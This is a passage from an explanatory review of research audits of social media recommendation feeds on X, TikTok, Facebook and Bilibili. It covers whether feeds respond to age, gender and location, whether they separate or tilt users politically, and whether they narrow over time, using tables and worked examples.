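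The researchers planned to create 1,120 accounts, but many failed X's verification during creation and 826 went live, or about 15 per group. These accounts were active for 13 days on average and received more than 200,000 posts in total. Each account split its sessions between X's personalised For You feed and its chronological Following feed.

The researchers studied six kinds of post: political, right-leaning, left-leaning, toxic and polarising posts, and posts by authors with large followings. For each kind, they subtracted its share of the chronological feed from its share of the personalised feed and checked whether the difference varied with the user's apparent age, gender or location.

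Averaged over all the personas, the feed hardly responded to age, location or gender. Of the 18 estimates, covering six kinds of post for each of the three signals, two were significant at the usual 5% level. The personalised feed added 0.8 percentage points more toxic content when the birth date was older, and 1.6 points less polarising content when the location was more urban. Neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and gender had no significant effect on any kind of post.

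That doesn't show that the effects are zero. The 95% confidence interval for a man's name, compared with a woman's, runs from about 1.5 points less political content to 3.3 points more. X also asks new users for a birth date but not a gender, so the experiment relied on X inferring gender from the names. If X never does this, the experiment can't show how it would use a gender it had learned some other way.

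An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If a man's name adds two points of left-leaning content to one persona's feed and takes two points from another's, the average effect is zero, although both feeds have changed. Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated the effects for each persona separately. Of the 252 estimates, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce, with some positive and others negative. The researchers also ran a joint test of whether all the persona-level effects could be zero for each kind of post, and rejected that hypothesis for all six kinds.

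X probably responded to some of these signals for some users. It is much harder to say for whom, or why the same change would push different personas' feeds in opposite directions. With about 15 accounts in each group, the estimate for any single persona is rough, and roughly half of the 26 significant estimates are probably flukes. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory. The finding is awkward for a theory of discrimination, since it suggests that particular people may get a different feed because of their apparent age or gender without any age group or gender faring worse overall.

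The accounts were new, and X might weigh profile information differently for established users. That probably makes the weak average effect more informative, since demographic data should matter most for new users. GPT-4o's behaviour is a bigger concern. It opened the replies to 57% of the posts and followed only 13 authors in more than 240,000 decisions, which is not how most people use X. It behaved this oddly in every group, so the behaviour shouldn't create a false effect of age or gender, but it might hide a real one.

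### What X's personalised feed added

The same accounts give a picture of how X's two feeds differed in content. Morosini and colleagues measured this with an amplification ratio:

A = (r₁ ÷ r₀ − 1) × 100%

Here r₁ is the average share of a given kind of post in the personalised feed, and r₀ is its average share in the chronological feed. An amplification ratio of zero means that this kind of post is equally common in both. Political posts made up 38.0% of the chronological feed and had an amplification ratio of +14.2%, so they made up about 43.4% of the personalised feed.

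The researchers also split the results by the persona's politics. In the table, an asterisk marks a figure whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | All personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
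| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By authors with large followings | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

Right-leaning posts gained almost equally among right-leaning and left-leaning personas, while left-leaning posts gained among neither. If X had been giving everyone more of their own side, each side's posts would have gained mainly among that side's personas. On an account's first day, when X had very little data on its behaviour, right-leaning posts already had a ratio of +29.8% and left-leaning posts −21.7%. The left-leaning figure shrank to about −6% over the first week. This tilt looks more like a general feature of X's feed at the time than like personalisation. Donald Trump had just won the election, and right-leaning posts may have been getting more engagement.

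Other rows do show personalisation. Left-leaning posts were less common in the personalised feed than in the chronological one for right-leaning personas, and toxic posts were much more common in it only for left-leaning personas. Users don't tell X their ideology when they sign up, so the personas' politics could affect the feed only through the accounts they followed and the posts they reacted to. These differences are therefore further evidence that the feed sorts by behaviour.

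The size of the splits is less certain. There were only eight left-leaning personas and six right-leaning ones, and they also differed in age, gender and home state. A percentage increase can also be large because the starting share is small. A rise from 2% to 3.6% and a rise from 10% to 18% are both increases of 80%, but the second adds five times as many toxic posts to the feed.

The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either. Each account chose whom to follow from X's page of suggestions before the experiment began, and followed almost nobody afterwards. The ratio therefore compares X's personalised feed with posts from accounts that X had also recommended. The personalised feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the ratio measures the whole effect of switching feeds, including but not limited to the effect of ranking.

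### Age, names and places on TikTok

Two recent audits of advertisements on TikTok varied the age that accounts declared. In *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) ran 24 accounts in March and April 2026, all following the same rules for liking, commenting and sharing. Half gave their age as 26 and were named Jacob or Emily, and half gave it as 46 and were named Michael or Jennifer. The names were popular in the accounts' stated years of birth.

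Advertisements made up 34.5% of what the younger accounts saw and 28.4% of what the older ones saw, a difference significant at the 5% level. They made up 32.9% for accounts with men's names and 30.1% for those with women's names, which was not a significant difference. The kinds of product advertised did not differ significantly by age or by name. According to Sabri and colleagues, an earlier TikTok audit by Kaplan and Sapiezynski also found that age made a difference and gender did not.

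The age result is less certain than it looks. Sabri and colleagues had also run a first study, with 32 accounts of the same two ages, to test the effect of different actions. They didn't draw conclusions about age from it, because each account performed only one kind of action and so behaved unnaturally. But in their figures for the individual accounts, the *older* accounts saw slightly more advertising, on average 29.9% against 28.9% for the younger ones. The accounts' actions made a clearer difference. Advertisements made up 25.7% of the feed for accounts that only scrolled, 30.8% for those that liked videos and 35.2% for those that shared them.

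Declared age matters a great deal where the law requires it to. The European Union's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used pairs of accounts in Germany to test TikTok's compliance in December 2025. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest and used the same rule for which videos to watch and like, but one gave an age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21.

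Over ten days, the adult account interested in fitness received 301 advertisements that TikTok had been paid to show, while the minor's account received none. For gaming, the adult received just over 200 and the minor 7. For beauty, the minor received more than the adult, 21 against 6, although hardly any of the minor's were about beauty. There were only three pairs of accounts, one for each interest, so chance could explain a modest difference, but it could hardly explain the one for fitness.

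Many other videos on TikTok promote products without TikTok being paid to show them, usually because a brand has paid the creator or runs the account. The ban doesn't cover these videos, and most carried no label. Although the birth date strongly affected the ads TikTok was paid to show, the subjects of these other videos closely followed the minors' viewing habits. Of the 148 shown to the minor interested in beauty, 136 were about beauty, compared with 5 of the 89 shown to the other two minors.

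Location also visibly affects what a feed shows. When Mosnar and colleagues moved accounts from the United States to France, Romania or Ukraine, the hashtags in their feeds overlapped with those in American accounts' feeds about a tenth as much as the American feeds overlapped with each other. Much of this difference must reflect language and the local supply of videos, though, and its size depends on the measure. When the researchers counted two videos as similar if they shared at least part of a hashtag, similarity fell only from 80–90% to around 65%.

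The findings may not last. Audits from about three years earlier had found that following a creator influenced TikTok's recommendations most, but when Mosnar and colleagues repeated them, watch time had the strongest influence. They also found that TikTok's records were missing most of the likes and follows their accounts had made through its website, so those actions may never have reached the recommender.

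### What equal habits leave out

Across these platforms, changing what an account does reliably changes its feed. Changing what it says about itself has a clear effect on paid advertising to minors, and changing where it appears to be has one on TikTok's videos. Beyond that, the evidence is weak and uneven: an age effect on TikTok that one study's own data only half support, and effects on X that vary from persona to persona. Names made no detectable difference on average on either platform. None of these audits changed a signal of race, which users don't normally declare when they sign up. (Advertisements for jobs and housing have a separate record, much of it from the courts.)

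There is therefore little evidence so far that ordinary feeds treat women differently *because they are women*. But the results from X don't count against the claim that women and men end up with different feeds, because Morosini and colleagues deliberately gave the accounts with men's names and those with women's names the same habits. Outside an experiment, men and women have different habits, and these are probably the main way gender affects a feed.

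## Do feeds separate people by politics?

If feeds respond mainly to habits, people with different politics should get different feeds because their habits differ. Someone who follows trade unions and someone who follows a gun-rights group will see different political posts even in a chronological feed. Researchers can therefore learn little about algorithmic profiling from a difference between left-leaning and right-leaning users' feeds until they measure how much each cause, such as whom users follow, contributes to it.

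Political separation in feeds has three sources. The first is whom people follow. The second is what they click, which determines what they read now and also affects later rankings. The third is the ranking itself, which moves some posts up and adds others from accounts the user doesn't follow. Researchers can't easily separate the effects of clicks and ranking, because turning off the ranking also removes the effect of past clicks.

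Separation also differs from a political tilt. If a platform adds the same ten right-leaning posts to every user's feed, the feeds of left-leaning and right-leaning users differ no more than before, though a left-wing party might still have grounds to complain.

### Facebook in the 2020 election

In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American users to compare all the political news that could have appeared in users' feeds, the news that did appear after ranking, and the news that users engaged with. The first set depends largely on users' friends, pages and groups. The second also reflects the ranking, and the third also reflects users' own choices.

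Ideological segregation was high in the first set and rose at each step. A substantial part of the news had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent. That part contained most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had identified as misinformation.

The rise in segregation after ranking is in dispute. Messing, a former Facebook researcher who co-wrote a similar study in 2015, points out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the rise appears when the researchers count whole websites but not when they count individual articles. Segregation here is an index that runs from 0, when both sides see the same things, to 1, when they see nothing in common. It equals the average conservative share of the audience for what conservatives see, minus the same average for what liberals see.

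Suppose each side gets half its news from YouTube, where the two sides watch entirely different videos, and half from a website that only its own side visits. YouTube's audience is half conservative. Counted by website, the conservative share of the audience averages 75% for the news conservatives see and 25% for the news liberals see, so the index is 0.5. Counted by individual item, the index is 1, because the two sides see none of the same items. If the ranking then drops every link to YouTube, perhaps because Facebook's own videos load faster, the index by website rises to 1, while the index by item stays at 1.

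Messing's argument for counting articles is persuasive, and González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warn that counting websites understates segregation. Even when articles are counted, the average combines different effects. Ranking slightly increased segregation for news that friends and pages shared and reduced it for news shared in groups. It also seems to have shown both conservatives and liberals somewhat more liberal content.

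An experiment from the same research programme, which Messing also discusses, gave some users a chronological feed. Facebook's ranking showed people more from both like-minded and opposing sources than the chronological feed did, and less from moderate or mixed sources. But it showed them less political content from like-minded sources. So most of the separation on Facebook in 2020 was already present in what people's friends, pages and groups shared.

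### Twitter's own experiment

When Twitter (renamed X in 2023) introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021), by researchers who worked for the company, compared this group with a sample of users who had the personalised feed. The chronological group included nearly two million daily active accounts. The study covered tweets by legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany between April and August 2020.

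The amplification ratio measures how much larger a share of users a party's tweets reach in the personalised feed than in the chronological one. A ratio of 100% means the share is twice as large. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party had a higher ratio than the main left-wing party. The gap was widest in Canada, at 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom, at 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

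Yet an individual politician's amplification had no significant association with party. One party can be amplified more than another even if its individual politicians are not, because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians in one party each reach 100 people in the chronological feed and 200 in the personalised one, an amplification of 100% each. If they reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed but share no audience in the personalised one, their party's reach rises from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. If two politicians in another party have the same individual reach but separate audiences in both feeds, their party's reach rises from 200 to 400, an amplification of only 100%.

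Random assignment makes this good evidence about ranking, though users in the chronological group still saw posts that others had found in their personalised feeds and shared. Huszár and colleagues think this made the measured effects smaller than the true effects. The experiment is weaker evidence about separation, because they did not divide the readers by politics. A Canadian Conservative's tweets may have reached more Liberals, more Conservatives, or more of both.

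### Follows and ranking on Twitter

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, directly compared the effects of follows and ranking. They ran 18 test accounts around the American midterm elections of November 2022. Each account began by following one Senate candidate and gradually followed more people. Some accounts added people whom their existing contacts had retweeted, and others added people Twitter suggested. The accounts never liked, posted or replied, so follows were the only behaviour the ranking could use.

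The researchers scored the authors in each feed from −1 (left) to +1 (right). On average, having a mainly right-leaning follow list instead of a mainly left-leaning one moved the score by 1.54. Switching from the chronological feed to the personalised one moved it 0.12 to the right. The follow list therefore had about thirteen times as large an effect as the ranking.

Even when the average shift is small, one kind of content can change a lot. Accounts with right-leaning follow lists saw at least one false or unsupported election rumour in 14% of sessions on the chronological feed and 28% on the personalised one. For left-leaning accounts the figures were 2.5% and 0.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The personalised feed showed all the accounts far fewer links to unreliable websites, though, mainly because it showed far fewer links of any kind.

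The accounts people follow can reflect a feed's ranking as well as their own preferences. Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, describes a later study in which X's personalised feed led people to follow more right-leaning accounts, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. Some of what researchers attribute to follows may therefore be a delayed effect of ranking.

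Real users' feeds show a similar pattern of separation. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected the chronological and personalised feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, matched 188 right-leaning users from this group with 188 left-leaning ones and measured how far users who saw the same accounts tended to share a political side, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means always. The score was 0.15 for the chronological feeds and 0.06 for the personalised ones, so the ranking made the two sides' feeds less separate.

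This may be partly because the ranking showed many users the same few people. The account of Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 users and in the personalised feeds of 179.

Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the personalised feed, whichever party the reader supported. The gain disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and whether it was verified. This suggests the ranking didn't favour these accounts for their politics, although the result was still unequal, as with gender and car videos.

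A French team found more signs of separation in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023). Among the accounts that 51 far-left volunteers followed, Twitter amplified posts from far-left ones by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 42.6%). Amplification fell as the accounts' politics moved further from the volunteers' own. For right-leaning accounts it was −11.2%, but the confidence interval for that figure includes zero. These figures cover only accounts the volunteers followed, whereas Efstratiou and colleagues looked at everything in the feed.

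### What X adds from strangers

By late 2024, about half of X's personalised feed came from accounts the user did not follow. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, studied that half for six weeks around the presidential election. They collected 9.79 million posts using 120 test accounts that never clicked on anything. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning news outlets and Democrats, 30 followed right-leaning outlets and Republicans, 30 followed a balanced mixture, and 30 followed nobody.

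No chronological feed exists for strangers' posts, so the researchers used the balanced accounts as their baseline. For each recommended author they calculated

a = (E₁ + 1) ÷ (E₀ + 1) − 1

Here E₁ is how often the author appeared per 1,000 posts in the partisan accounts' feeds, and E₀ is the same figure for the balanced accounts. Posts near the top of the feed count for more. An author with a figure of 3 in the left-leaning accounts' feeds and 1 in the balanced ones has an amplification of 100%. (Adding 1 to both figures stops authors who hardly ever appear from producing enormous ratios.)

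X mostly showed left-leaning and right-leaning accounts more content from their own side. Among the 50 authors it recommended most to left-leaning accounts, those it amplified gained an average of 37% in exposure. The equivalent figure for right-leaning accounts was 30%. Left-leaning accounts saw some authors, including Musk, much less often than the balanced accounts did.

X needed only a handful of follows to fill the rest of the feed with like-minded strangers. The effect is probably weaker for most people, because these accounts followed only news outlets and politicians, which gave X little except politics to base its recommendations on. Real users also follow other accounts, such as football clubs and relatives.

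The feeds of the accounts that followed nobody also tilted right. Among the 20 authors X showed these accounts most, right-leaning authors made up 30% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13%. This fits Morosini and colleagues' finding, described in the previous section, that X's feed favoured right-leaning posts that November even for left-leaning personas.

### TikTok around the 2024 election

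The TikTok audits exclude follows and vary what accounts watch. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, created 21 new accounts a week from April to November 2024 that appeared to be in New York, Texas and Georgia. Accounts in the partisan groups spent a day watching up to 400 videos favouring one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Accounts in a neutral group skipped the first day. Of 567 runs, 323 lasted long enough to use.

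Both partisan groups received more videos favouring their own side than the neutral accounts did, so watching alone can separate feeds by party. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos received from theirs. The Democratic-trained accounts also received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Most of the imbalance came from videos attacking a party rather than videos praising one.

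Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the popularity of Republican videos could explain the imbalance they had observed. They simulated 48 feeds that chose videos by likes, shares, comments, follower counts and similar figures. None came close to the observed imbalance, and most leaned Democratic. They also tested whether TikTok showed Democratic-trained accounts the Republican videos that attracted more comments from Democrats, and found that it did not.

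That makes public popularity a poor explanation, but it leaves out watch time, which may matter most. Watch time had the strongest influence on recommendations in the audit by Mosnar and colleagues, but TikTok doesn't publish it for individual videos. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate that a hidden measure of engagement would need a partisan gap 98 times as large as the gap in likes to explain their result. This is weaker evidence against a hidden measure if the gap in likes was small. Their political labels also cover only about a quarter of recommended videos, those with English transcripts.

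A smaller audit found strong separation with little sign of imbalance between left and right. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) trained accounts in April 2025 by searching for partisan channels, such as Fox News or MSNBC, and watching their videos. In a pilot, watching partisan videos without searching had not been enough to train the accounts. After the training, 45% of the videos TikTok recommended to nine left-leaning accounts were left-leaning and 5% were right-leaning. For eight right-leaning accounts, 41% were right-leaning and 6% were left-leaning. These figures somewhat overstate the training's effect, because the researchers dropped three accounts that didn't respond to it.

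Yan and Wu mainly asked whether such accounts see the same comments under the same video. They sent the 17 trained accounts and five untrained ones to 65 election videos from politically central channels, chosen because both sides had commented on them. The accounts saw nearly the same comments. Yan and Wu measured the difference between two sets of top-ten comments as one minus their overlap, and the average was below 0.08 on every video. Two sets that differ by one comment score 0.18, so most pairs of accounts must have seen the same ten.

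On about a quarter of the videos, however, the researchers found that the order of comments clearly differed more between accounts from different political groups than between accounts from the same group. The order matters because TikTok's website fits only five or six comments on a screen, and a reader may assume the first few represent the general view.

It is less clear whether the reordering puts comments that match an account's politics first. Comments tended to be reordered most strongly where one side dominated them, so a new order can't change the political mix much. Only five videos with strongly reordered comments had enough from both sides to examine. On some of these, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments nearer the top. Left-leaning accounts had no such consistent pattern, and on one video they saw left-leaning comments in one of the top positions less often than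 right-leaning accounts did.

### Posts that clash with the user's values

All these studies classify posts or authors by political side. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether X's feed matches what its users say they care about. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The participants rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal achievement, and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model then estimated which values each post expressed.

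The analysis covers only posts from accounts the participants followed. It compares the values common in all those posts with the values that made a post more likely to appear in the personalised feed. It also compares each set with a participant's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

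| Compared with participants' own values | All participants | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.302 | no difference by party | no difference by party |
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, and the ranking then favoured the posts that fitted those values least. In a replication, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.037, for Republicans. The finding that Democrats' feeds clash with their values therefore looks reliable, as does the gap between the parties, but the finding that Republicans' feeds also clash with theirs does not.

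Epstein and colleagues think replies are part of the cause. In both parties, the posts that participants liked and reposted matched their values well, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, with a correlation of 0.056 for Republicans and −0.070 for Democrats. People often reply to argue, and X's 2023 formula heavily favoured posts predicted to draw replies.

Suppose Mara has a 10% chance of liking a post about a union victory and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a post that mocks strikers, the chances are 1% and 3%. With the 2023 weights (0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply), the first post scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 and the second scores 0.005 + 0.405 = 0.41, so the post she dislikes ranks first. If she replies to it, the system may predict more replies to similar posts.

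This explanation is plausible but is based on few replies. The engagement data contained 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 participants, and only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test the mechanism causally.

A ranking that favoured the same values for everybody could be a simpler explanation for at least part of the party gap. X's ranking favoured posts expressing tradition, conformity to rules and security, and held back posts expressing care for others and for nature. If Democrats tend to give more weight to the second group of values, such a ranking would conflict with their values more often, whether or not they replied to anything. Epstein told 404 Media, for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that X may also have more right-wing content.

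X has changed its ranking since the study, and Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in response to the study that X no longer favours replies in the same way. In July 2026, X began giving predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, which Bier said had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. That figure comes from a post on X, without published data.

The ranking did not amplify posts that matched participants' values, which is hard to reconcile with the popular picture of a feed that only agrees with its user. A feed can show people posts that conflict with their values and still treat groups unequally. Democrats and Republicans followed accounts that suited them equally well, but the ranking then served Democrats worse, judged by their own stated values.

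Whether that leaves Democrats worse off depends on what people want from a feed. Some would choose to hear from opponents, and Epstein warned that a feed matched perfectly to people's values could become an echo chamber. But users don't seem to have wanted the clash that X produced. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's users were less likely to prefer the political tweets that its ranking selected, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side.

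### Why the results differ

Some of the studies seem to contradict each other. Much of the conflict comes from what each one used as a baseline.

| Study | Feed | Compared with | More separation by party? | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| González-Bailón and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | News available before ranking | By website yes, by article no | Slightly liberal |
| Huszár and colleagues | Twitter, 2020 | Chronological feed | Not measured | Right, in six of seven countries |
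| Duskin and colleagues | Twitter, 2022 | Chronological feed | Small next to follows | Slightly right |
| Efstratiou and colleagues | Twitter, 2023 | Chronological feed | Less | Right, before controls |
| Ye and colleagues | X, 2024 | Accounts with balanced follows | More | Right, for new accounts |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | TikTok, 2024 | Accounts trained on the other party, or untrained | More | Republican |

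A personalised feed looks most divisive when compared with the feed of someone who has given the platform no partisan signals, or balanced ones, but harmless or even unifying when compared with what the same users would have seen from the accounts they follow. Both can be true. Suppose 90% of the political posts from the accounts a left-leaning user follows are left-leaning, compared with 10% for a right-leaning user, a gap of 80 points. The platform then fills half of each feed with strangers' posts, of which 70% are left-leaning for the first user and 30% for the second. Each user mostly gets like-minded strangers, as Ye and colleagues found. But the complete feeds are now 80% and 20% left-leaning, and the gap has shrunk to 60 points, in line with what Efstratiou and colleagues found.

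A TikTok account can get a partisan feed without following anyone, so the reassuring comparison with a follow list isn't possible there. The user's viewing and searches shape the feed, as the accounts they follow do on X.

Since Musk took over Twitter in October 2022, the company has changed both its ranking and the share of posts from strangers. Ye and colleagues suggest these changes may explain why they found X reinforcing users' preferences when some earlier studies had found it moving users towards the centre. But their audit used a different baseline from those studies, so it can't show that the change of ownership caused the difference.

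The evidence for a right-leaning tilt on Twitter and X is more consistent, since studies using several methods found it in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. There is no evidence that personalised ranking must tilt right, and on Facebook in 2020 it seems to have tilted slightly left. Outside the United States, the best evidence is still Twitter's own experiment, which predates Musk's takeover and so can't show whether Canadian or German users' feeds on X tilt right today.

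## Does a feed narrow what one person sees over time?

Narrowing is a change in one person's feed over time, so evidence of political separation doesn't settle whether feeds narrow. Critics predicted narrowing well before anyone had measured it, and the earliest version of the argument blamed readers more than software.

### From echo chambers to filter bubbles

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "echo chamber" into this debate. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind it. The internet offers so many sources that people can choose those that already agree with them. They then hear their own opinions repeated, like-minded groups drift apart and become more extreme, and the public loses the exchange of views that helps a democracy reach agreement. In his later work, Sunstein wrote that algorithms also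 contribute to this.

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser attributed narrowing mainly to algorithms, arguing that software picks much of what people see and creates "a unique universe of information" around each of them. He warned that this leaves less room for chance encounters, strengthens confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes) and amounts to "invisible autopropaganda".

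Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* that these are several different worries. They don't all fit together easily. Pariser also wrote that news about sex, power and gossip gets into the bubble most easily. If so, everyone's bubble would contain much the same kind of gossip, which is hard to reconcile with a unique universe for each person. Bruns (2019) writes in *Filter bubble* that neither Pariser nor Sunstein clearly defined his term.

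*What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels and colleagues, 2022) proposes a testable definition of a technological filter bubble, "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time". The decrease can be in any kind of diversity, but it has to result from choices made by those with a stake in the recommendations, such as the platform. If Mara's news recommendations become less varied in an election week only because newspapers are publishing little besides election coverage, the decrease doesn't count as a filter bubble.

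A feed that was narrow on the first day and stayed that way is not a filter bubble under the definition by Michiels and colleagues, which requires diversity to fall over time. Tech Policy Press' *From filter bubbles, echo chambers, and rabbit holes to feedback loops* lists other definitions under which it could still be one, including any information network that leaves out relevant voices. The definition by Michiels and colleagues fits the claim about narrowing best, but it counts a fall in "any kind of diversity", which makes a bubble fairly easy to find. A feed can lose topics while gaining political views, so researchers need to specify which kind of diversity fell.

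### How a mild preference can take over a feed

The usual explanation for narrowing is a feedback loop. Suppose Mara's feed shows only car videos and cookery videos, starting with 50 of each. She clicks on 60% of the car videos she sees and 40% of the cookery videos. After every 100 videos, the platform divides the next 100 in proportion to her clicks on the last 100.

In the first round she sees 50 car videos and clicks on 30, and sees 50 cookery videos and clicks on 20. Cars got 30 of her 50 clicks, so they make up 60% of the next round. There she clicks on 36 of 60 car videos and 16 of 40 cookery videos, which gives cars 36 of 52 clicks, or 69%. If s is the share of car videos in one round, the share in the next is

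s′ = 0.6s ÷ (0.6s + 0.4(1 − s))

Each round multiplies the ratio of car videos to cookery videos by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The table shows four rounds of this. Its last column shows a milder version, in which the platform always splits a fifth of the feed evenly between the two topics and her clicks decide the rest.

| Rounds of clicks | Cars, if clicks decide everything | Entropy | Cars, if a fifth is always split evenly |
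|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 bit | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.97 bits | 58% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.89 bits | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 0.78 bits | 68% |
| 4 | 84% | 0.65 bits | 71% |
| Many | 100% | 0 bits | 76% |

Mara's tastes never change in this example. She likes cookery two-thirds as much as cars, so a feed that matched her tastes would stop at 60% cars. The loop goes past that point because it counts her clicks without adjusting for how often the feed showed her each topic.

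Cookery doesn't disappear from the feed because a fixed fifth is split evenly between cars and cookery, while the other four-fifths follows her clicks. When cars reach 76% of the feed, they get about 83% of her clicks. Four-fifths of the feed at 83% cars and one-fifth at 50% gives 76% again, so the mix stops changing, with an entropy of about 0.79 bits.

The model leaves out a lot. Mara may get bored and click on car videos less often as they pile up. If her click rate for them has dropped to 40%, the same as her rate for cookery, by the time they fill 70% of the feed, the feed settles at 70% cars. Her tastes may also change. If she comes to prefer cookery by the same margin as she once preferred cars, four rounds of clicks undo the previous four, but if the feed has already reached 100% cars, she has no cookery videos to click on. New kinds of video also appear all the time, and she can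 search for whatever she likes.

The speed also depends on how many of her past clicks the platform counts. If it used all of them instead of only those from the latest round, cars would have reached 70% after four rounds instead of 84%. The model therefore shows that a mild preference can take over a feed, but not how often this happens.

### Following real feeds

In *How should we measure filter bubbles* (2023), Michiels and colleagues tested their definition on data from real users of two western European news websites that recommended articles by collaborative filtering. The variety of topics recommended to a user fell slightly in the first weeks after the user signed up, but they found no evidence that political variety fell. A news website publishes far fewer items than a video platform and has editors to choose them, so it may offer less scope for narrowing.

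*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research in which TikTok amplified videos matching a user's interests, often within 200 recommendations. According to the same article, the median user watches about 90 videos a day, so 200 is a little over two days of viewing.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, followed 68 test accounts for up to 16 days. Most simulated an interest in cookery and in one divisive subject: the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccines, climate change or American politics. A language model checked whether each video matched the account's interests. The account watched, liked and bookmarked videos that did, and skipped the rest after a second or two.

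For accounts that began by watching both subjects, about 70% of the feed soon matched their interests. Among accounts that began with only the divisive subject, those interested in American politics mostly got between 60% and 80%. TikTok usually kept about 10–20% of their feeds for other things, a real-world counterpart to Mara's fixed fifth. Near the end of the third and sixth days, it went back to showing them mostly unrelated videos before returning to their interests.

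Cookery often crowded out the divisive subject. Among the accounts that began by watching only the divisive subject, the eight interested in climate change saw six videos about it between them in 15 days. The eight interested in vaccines saw 126, and the eight interested in American politics saw 5,117. All of these accounts responded to cookery and to their own subject in the same way. In Mara's loop, equal click rates would leave the mix where it started, so something other than clicks must have changed it here. Popularity may explain some of the change, since cookery videos are plentiful and popular. But Pecher and colleagues doubt that it explains everything, because hashtags about vaccines were about as popular as those about American politics. TikTok may limit videos on subjects that attract misinformation.

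Four other accounts watched both left-leaning and right-leaning videos. The left-leaning share of their political recommendations rose from roughly 85% early on to 90%. Four accounts over nine days in January 2026 can't show a lasting trend, and events in the United States that month may have affected what was popular.

In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured variety more directly, on the Chinese video platform Bilibili. They trained two simulated users on the viewing records of two real people and counted the categories in each run of 50 videos. After 800 interactions, one simulated user was seeing 20% fewer categories and the other 40% fewer.

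Zhao and colleagues then tested whether a user could get out of a narrowed feed. They reversed each simulated user's habits, so that it spent the most time on what it would previously have skipped, and compared the mix of categories before and after. On their scale, 0 means the mix didn't change and 1 means the two mixes had no category in common. Bilibili scored 0.34 for one user and 0.27 for the other. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, scored 0.29 and 0.11, so the second user's feed hardly changed. But feeds change anyway, and the test had no comparison user who kept the same habits, so it is hard to say how much of any score came from the reversal.

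New accounts probably make narrowing look worse than it is for established users. A new account's feed starts out general, so almost any personalisation will reduce variety at first. Whether the fall continues matters more. On TikTok it seems to level off within days, as it does in the version of Mara's feed with a fixed fifth. However, none of these accounts ran long enough to show what happens over a year.

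### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

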